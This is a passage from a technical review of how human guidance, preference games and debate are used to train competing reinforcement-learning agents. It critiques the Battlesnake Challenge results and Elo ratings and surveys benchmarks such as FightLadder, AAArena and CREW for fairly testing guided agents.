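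However, the penalty makes the solution depend on the starting model. In the even circle, suppose the starting model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 54% A, 16% B and 30% C, and people prefer a rival that always gives C in about 54% of comparisons. With τ = 0.01, the equilibrium is 34% A, 29% B and 37% C, and the rival's advantage almost disappears. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that a different algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without a penalty, provided that some equilibrium uses every answer.

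Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current model against a blend of itself and the starting model. For small problems, they proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so there is no need to store earlier ones. They also trained language models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results. These are the percentages of comparisons in which it preferred each model to one trained on a reward model:

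| Opponent during training | Preferred to the reward-trained model |
| --- | --- |
| The starting model only | 14.8 |
| The current model only | 48.9 |
| A blend, with a weight of one eighth on the starting model | 59.8 |

Training against one fixed opponent produced a player that was weak overall, as it had with Littman's soccer players. Munos and colleagues caution that the last row does not prove their method is better, because the two approaches used different learned judges and the experiment was small.

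A fixed set of comparisons may also be too narrow. Ye and colleagues found that a model's ability to learn from old data depends on whether the data cover the equilibrium policy against every rival, a condition similar to the unilateral coverage that Markov games require. They consider such coverage unrealistic because long texts vary so much, and they recommend collecting new comparisons during training. They also found that, on one set of reasoning tests, a preference model that compared answers directly picked the better one 94.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a reward model trained on the same data.

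Other researchers have changed the number of players or the order of play. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) let a model compete with several others at once, because a single opponent may represent people's varied preferences poorly. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the players move in turn, so the second can see the first's answer and improve on it instead of guessing which answer it has to beat.

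### When the agents' game has its own score

Both games could help people judge competing agents. Few people can follow a whole StarCraft match well enough to say which side made better decisions. Two models could debate that question and direct the judge to the few moments they disagree about. Irving and colleagues' proposal allows for this, since debaters can reveal small parts of a question that is too large to show in full. A preference game could combine the opinions of spectators who like different styles of driving, without arbitrarily choosing one style when their preferences form a cycle.

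The experiments on debate and preference games measure whether a judge finds the right answer or prefers a piece of work. They don't measure how an agent does in a separate contest with its own rules, against an opponent trying to exploit it, so they don't show that such judgements would make an agent harder to beat.

Suppose spectators of rock-paper-scissors find rock exciting, so 70% of the time they prefer a player who shows rock to one who doesn't, whatever the result. If their preference decides the winner, the equilibrium is to play rock every round. No rival can please these spectators more than an agent that does this, but a rival who always plays paper beats it every round under the ordinary rules.

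If the spectators instead always prefer the player who won the round, the preference game is rock-paper-scissors itself, and its equilibrium is the usual one of playing each move with equal probability. The rules alone would then be enough to determine the winner. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the same connection for debate, since any two-player zero-sum game is in effect a debate about who wins it. Irving and colleagues likewise treat a program that learns Go by self-play as a debater judged by the rules of Go. Rhetoric can't affect that judgment, and the program needs no human feedback.

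## Benchmarks and how to tell whether guidance helped

If a game's own rules decide the winner, the obvious way to test whether human guidance helped is to have guided and unguided agents play each other. Chung and colleagues did this in the Battlesnake Challenge, a test bed they built at Amazon Web Services and released in 2020. They knew of no earlier test bed for evaluating human guidance in multi-agent RL. They ran two contests, and the results they reported disagree, although they wrote that the results agreed.

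### Snakes, rules and rewards

Battlesnake is a multiplayer version of the arcade game Snake. Three to five snakes usually share a square board of 7 × 7, 11 × 11 or 19 × 19 cells. Each snake starts at the edge with 100 health. Every turn, it moves one cell up, down, left or right and loses 1 health. Eating food restores its health to 100 and makes it one cell longer. A snake dies if it leaves the board, runs into its own body or another snake's, or runs out of health. If two heads collide, the shorter snake dies, or both do if they are equally long. The last snake alive wins.

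A snake can also try to reverse, but it then hits its own body and dies. Chung and colleagues call reversing a forbidden move, although the game allows it.

The game is modeled as a Markov game in which each snake sees the whole board as a grid with three layers: food, its own body, and the other snakes. A cell with part of a body has the value 1 and a cell with a head has the value 5. The last survivor gets a reward of 1, a snake that dies gets −1, and every snake gets 0.002 for each turn it survives. Over 350 turns, this survival bonus adds up to 0.7 before discounting, and all the snakes can collect it at once. The game is therefore not quite zero-sum, since two snakes that avoid each other both do better.

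Each snake learns its own policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. A second network estimates how much reward the snake can expect from each position.

Chung and colleagues then wrote four rules that a person might want a snake to follow:

1. Don't hit a wall.
2. Don't make a forbidden move.
3. Go and eat when health is low.
4. Kill other snakes by eating or trapping them.

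The first two rules are right whatever the opponents do, and a programmer can usually write each as a single condition. The other two take several moves to carry out, and killing a snake also requires anticipating what it will do. Chung and colleagues warn that the third rule could make snakes prioritize food too much, and the fourth could make them too aggressive. Their published results cover only the first two rules.

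A rule can mask the snake's actions, overwrite them, or add a penalty, such as 0.4 for hitting a wall. The mask stays in force when the trained snake competes.

Chung and colleagues describe all this as human-in-the-loop learning, but people contributed only before training began. Nobody watched the snakes learn, rated them or intervened during training.

### Two contests that disagree

Chung and colleagues measured how long the longest-lived of five snakes survived during training on an 11 × 11 board. After 10 million steps, it lasted a little over 250 turns without guidance, about 300 with wall hits masked, and over 350 with forbidden moves masked. Penalizing forbidden moves helped less, partly because even unguided snakes soon learned to avoid most of them. Their average number of forbidden moves fell from 10 to about 3 in the first million steps.

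Survival time is a poor measure of competitive strength, though, because games get longer when all five snakes avoid each other and would get shorter if one snake became very good at killing the rest.

The contests took place in the public Battlesnake arena. Anyone can enter a program there, but Chung and colleagues had only their own snakes play each other. They entered an unguided snake and one snake for each way of applying the forbidden-move rule. First, all four played 30 games together, with 4 points for the last survivor, 3 for the second last, and so on. Then each pair played ten games. The last five columns show how many of those one-against-one games each snake won:

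| Snake | Mean score with four snakes | Deaths from forbidden moves | Against no guidance | Against masking | Against penalties | Against overwriting | Total of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 2.20 | 26.6% | – | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Masking | 2.53 | 0% | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Penalties | 2.90 | 13.3% | 7 | 9 | – | 1 | 17 |
| Overwriting | 2.33 | 0% | 4 | 8 | 9 | – | 21 |

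Chung and colleagues conclude that guided snakes consistently outperform unguided ones and that penalties work best. The four-snake games support this, but in the one-against-one games overwriting came first and masking came last, behind the unguided snake. Chung and colleagues also suggest that overwriting may have introduced poor moves, yet the snake guided by overwriting beat the one guided by penalties 9–1.

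Some of this disagreement could be real. With four snakes on the board, a cautious snake can finish second by staying away while the others fight, but it can't do that with only one opponent.

Much of the difference could also be luck. In the four-snake games, a single game's score has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the standard error is about 0.2 for the mean of 30 games and about 0.3 for the difference between two such means. Only the gap of 0.7 between penalties and no guidance is more than twice that, and it is the largest of six gaps.

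Ten games are even weaker evidence of which of two snakes is better. Two equally good players would produce a split at least as uneven as 6–4 75% of the time, 7–3 34% of the time, and 8–2 11% of the time. Only a split at least as uneven as 9–1, which has a 2% chance, is hard to attribute to luck. If a snake wins six games out of ten, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

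The one-against-one results also go in a circle. The unguided snake beat overwriting 6–4, overwriting beat penalties 9–1, and penalties beat the unguided snake 7–3. Replacing penalties with masking gives a second circle. Small samples often produce such circles by chance, even without a real rock-paper-scissors relationship. If four equally good snakes played each other and no pair tied, the results would contain at least one circle 62.5% of the time.

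In this case, one link in both circles is almost certainly an accident. The overwriting snake is the unguided snake with a rule added. It plays in exactly the same way until the unguided snake would make a forbidden move, which would kill it at once. The rule then makes it do something else, so it can't do worse against any given opponent. Two copies of the unguided snake would each win half of their games, leaving draws aside, so the overwriting snake must win at least half of its games against the unguided one in the long run. (This assumes that both snakes used the same trained network, as the description of the experiment suggests.)

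Both circles depend on the unguided snake's 6–4 win. If that result were reversed, the snakes would rank consistently, from best to worst, as overwriting, penalties, masking and no guidance.

But even this order would apply only to four particular policies. Chung and colleagues entered one randomly chosen policy for each method, so penalties may have beaten masking 9–1 because one training run went well and the other went badly. More games between the same policies wouldn't show whether the method or the training run made the difference.

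### Ratings and circles

Researchers often summarise results like these with Elo ratings. A player whose rating is d points higher than an opponent's should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

After each game, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was unexpected. Like Bradley-Terry scores, these ratings can't represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. When the ratings are fitted to the one-against-one snake games, overwriting has a predicted win rate of 70% against no guidance and 61% against penalties, but its actual win rates were 40% and 90%.

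Elo has no predictive power in games like rock-paper-scissors, according to *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019). *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that in games that break Elo's assumptions, the ratings also depend on how often each pair of players meets, even though they still have a unique fixed point. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies of an agent can also distort ratings. Suppose a pool contains one player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses scissors, and two who always choose paper. Scissors beats two of its three opponents and rock beats only one, so scissors gets the top rating just because someone entered paper twice. An experimenter could unintentionally inflate a guided agent's rating in the same way, by testing it mostly against saved copies of the unguided agent it learned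 to beat.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced one remedy, Nash averaging. It treats the choice of an agent from the pool as a game, finds the most evenly spread equilibrium, and scores each agent against that mixture of agents. The two paper players then split the one-third weight that a single paper player would have had, so the copy doesn't affect the scores, and rock, paper and scissors all score 0. The choice of averaging method can change conclusions. When *Re-evaluating Evaluation* applied Nash averaging to results from Atari games, human performance tied with the best agents of the time.

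It is uncertain how often circles matter in practice. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that many real games are mostly transitive, meaning that circles are rare, but describes StarCraft II as highly non-transitive. Even without circles, Elo can misjudge how often the better player wins. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Adding up the first two rating differences would give A only a 57% chance against C.

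Publishing the win rate for every pair avoids having to decide this in advance. Chung and colleagues published theirs, so readers can check their conclusions.

### What a fair test needs

Training each method several times would be the most important improvement. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. The benchmark has 12 StarCraft II scenarios, each based on one of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of cunning tactics. In one, the enemy attacks a base that the learners' army can't reach in time. The learners should instead march on the enemy's base, which makes the attackers hurry home and arrive in groups small enough to beat.

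Hong and colleagues trained 21 algorithms once in every scenario, and then trained the nine best three times. In one scenario, the algorithm Qatten won 29% of games on average, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. One run winning 87% of its games and the other two winning none would produce those figures. In that case, an experimenter with only one run would have concluded either that Qatten nearly solved the scenario or that it was useless there.

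If the true win rates of different training runs have a standard deviation of σ, and each of k runs plays n games, the standard error of the method's average win rate is at most

√(σ²/k + 0.25/(kn))

Suppose σ is 15 percentage points and there is time for 1,000 games. Playing them all in a single run gives a standard error of about 15 points, while splitting them evenly across ten runs reduces it to 5. The Connect Four experiments with designed rewards had the same problem as the single run, since their 180 games per condition came from only three networks.

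Guided agents also need to face a varied set of opponents. *Pommerman* (2018), a four-agent game based on Bomberman in which players lay bombs, offers one way to find them, because researchers can enter their agents in public competitions. Experiments may still use a single program as the opponent. *Backplay* (2018) used demonstrations to train Pommerman agents in five runs, starting them near the end of a demonstrated game and gradually moving the start earlier. The demonstrator was the program that had won a competition in June 2018, and the opponents were copies of it. The agents learned to throw bombs, which the demonstrator had never done, but an agent can do well against copies of one program by finding that program's weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) adds variety in training by using a population of agents that play each other.

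A much larger pool comes from the Tsinghua University Agent Competition, an annual contest in which people write programs to play a new game. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, collected 1,920 of these programs from 12 past games for a benchmark called AAArena. Language models write a program for each game and revise it based on how it plays. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of the games, including a snake game with 141 human-written programs. No model did so in the other six.

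AAArena also shows that practice opponents matter. When the model GLM-5.3 could practise only against the four strongest programs, it did worse in all three games tested than when it chose its own opponents, climbed a ladder of opponents or faced them at random. An experiment on human guidance should therefore give guided and unguided agents the same opportunities to practise. It should also reserve some opponents for the final test. In AAArena, the models see their programs' results against the full pool up to 16 times, and the best result becomes their final score, so the score may partly reflect luck or a program that suits this pool particularly well.

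Even a large pool can miss the opponent that matters most, which is one trained specifically to beat the agent. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, made such a test part of their benchmark. FightLadder supports five fighting games, and agents see only the images on the screen. In Street Fighter, Li and colleagues trained agents with five methods, took the highest-rated agent from each, and then trained a PPO agent to exploit it. These are the results for agents playing on the left side of the screen:

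| Training method | Training steps, in millions | Elo rating | Games won by the exploiter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each player learns independently | 46 | 1,082 | 96% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 51 | 1,080 | 96% |
| Fictitious self-play, against past versions | 262 | 1,079 | 100% |
| Policy-space response oracles, a growing set of best replies | 176 | 1,262 | 97% |
| League training, as in AlphaStar | 647 | 1,682 | 94% |

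The league agent's rating is 600 points higher than the independent learner's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games between the two. Yet exploiters beat both agents almost every time, winning between 88% and 95% of games when they played on the right side. A perfect player in a symmetric game would hold an exploiter to 50% of games. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. If a person's advice had raised an agent's rating by 600 points here, the advice would have seemed very successful, even though the agent would have remained almost as easy to beat.

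The comparison in the table is also unequal, because the league trained for about 14 times as many steps as the independent learners. Li and colleagues stopped the independent learners when their ratings levelled off, so more training might not have helped them much. But in a test of guidance, any extra computing could account for the whole effect. Even the Battlesnake comparison may be slightly uneven. All four snakes trained for 2,500 episodes, but a snake that survives longer makes more moves in each episode and so has more to learn from.

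AAArena sets a fixed budget of 128 practice matches and 16 tests against the full pool, though it doesn't equalise the computing that models use to think about their matches. Researchers can change the budget to check whether a result depends on it. Yang and colleagues tripled GLM-5.3's budget in four games where it had done poorly. Its best program kept its rank in two games and rose from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th in the other two. Researchers could compare guided and unguided agents at several budgets in the same way, since guidance that only saves time should matter less as training goes on.

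An evaluation of guidance should also count the time people spend. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had 50 people each guide agents for about 30 minutes, or about 25 hours in total. The same research group paid its trainers $20 a session in the GUIDE experiments. Participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) each spent about an hour on the study, which included reading instructions, practising rating and filling in a questionnaire about their workload as well as giving feedback. A programmer can write the rule against forbidden moves in a few minutes and use it in every later training run. Live guidance is therefore worthwhile only if it helps more than what a programmer could have done in the same time.

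Experiments that use simulated teachers should include some human teachers for comparison. CREW can produce simulated feedback, but Zhang and colleagues say that it should be used only to find bugs. The simulated feedback relies on knowledge that nobody would have about a new task. In their treasure-hunting game, agents trained with simulated feedback did best, ahead of those trained by people. A fair comparison would change only the teacher, but the simulated feedback went to one learning algorithm and the human feedback to another, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the teachers.

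It is also useful to measure separately whether agents did what people wanted. In one of the StarCraft scenarios, an algorithm won 93% of its games without using the intended stratagem. Correct advice may also fail to help if the agent can't carry it out. Hong and colleagues gave four language models, including GPT-5, written advice at three levels of detail. The models won only 1 of 144 games with the most detailed advice, which included the solution, and 2 of 288 with less detailed advice. Newer models would probably do better.

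### Which platforms let people guide learning agents

Few benchmarks meet more than a couple of these requirements, and those with the best opponents tend to have the least human involvement. This table describes the published experiments on five of them:

| Platform | Training runs per method | Opponents in the tests | Trained exploiter | Human input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battlesnake Challenge | 1 in the arena | The other three snakes | No | Rules written before training |
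| FightLadder | Several agents from each method's population | Agents from all the methods, and the game's built-in players | Yes | People play against trained agents |
| HLSMAC | 1, or 3 for the best nine | Scripted armies | No | People designed the scenarios |
| AAArena | 3 | 44 to 323 human-written programs per game | No | People wrote the opponents |
| CREW | 50, one for each person | A scripted hider in the one competitive task | No | Live ratings during training |

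Pommerman is closest to FightLadder and AAArena in this respect. Chung and colleagues point out that it has no built-in way to add human knowledge to an agent.

CREW is therefore the only one of these platforms on which people have guided agents during training. A person can watch and rate an agent, take control of it for a while, or play as one of the characters. Sessions can run in parallel, which let Zhang and colleagues complete all 50 within a week. Its hide-and-seek game can have several hiders and seekers, each controlled by a person or a learning program, so people could guide one side in a contest between learners. In the published one-on-one game, however, the hider follows fixed rules. Agents that people trained in that game with a version of Deep TAMER did about as well as agents that learned without human help.

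A later experiment on CREW had much better results with a team. In *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three seekers chased three faster hiders around an arena with obstacles. By default, each seeker went after the nearest hider it could see. One person could take over any seeker at any time, for example to cut off an escape route, while the others kept to the default. The researchers trained a network to imitate the default behaviour, then trained it further on 40 minutes of this person's play. In simulation, the trained seekers had a success rate of 84.2%, compared with 36.4% for the default behaviour. With real robots, the rates were 80% and 55%.

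This is impressive for 40 minutes of one person's time, but it leaves the main question about competition open because the hiders didn't learn. They were scripted to escape along the best route they could calculate, so the person may have discovered just how to trap hiders that behave this way. The seekers also learned by imitation alone, so the experiment doesn't show how live guidance would combine with RL.

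Newer platforms make it easier to put people and learning agents in the same game, but most treat the person as a player. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) provides tools for building multi-agent games and running them in a web browser. Waiting for a server to respond at every frame can make a fast game unplayable, so each player's browser runs its own copy of the game and corrects it when the other players' moves arrive. According to McDonald and Gonzalez, HIPPO-Gym lets people teach an agent but supports only one agent at a time, and CrowdPlay, which collected demonstrations in multi-agent games, has not been maintained since 2025. *NiceWebRL* (2025) puts people into existing single-agent and multi-agent environments online, and includes a case study on developing an agent that cooperates with human partners.

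*MOSAIC* (Mousa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets people, trained policies and language models play in the same game. People take part to evaluate the agents, not to teach them. But MOSAIC can run several players from the same random seeds, which would be valuable in a test of guidance. If guided and unguided snakes started from the same positions and food appeared in the same places, less of the difference in their results would be due to luck.

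In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (November 2026), a person can take over one of several agents and overwrite its action at each step, but only after the agents have finished learning.

SHARPIE is the most promising platform for live guidance. Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (2025) designed it to support ratings, demonstrations, preferences and handovers of control with several people and several agents. One planned use is a predator-prey chase in which people and agents work as a team. SHARPIE was still in development when they described it, and they reported no experiments with it.

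The components of a fair test of live guidance for competing agents therefore exist, but on different platforms. For example, 20 people could each rate one snake for 30 minutes, ten hours in total, while every snake on the board was learning. Another 20 training runs could use a simulated teacher and 20 more could use none, all with the same number of moves. Each of the 60 trained snakes would then play the same unfamiliar opponents from the same starting positions, as well as an exploiter trained against it. If training an exploiter takes as much computing as training a snake, adding the exploiters would roughly double the computing required but take no more human time.
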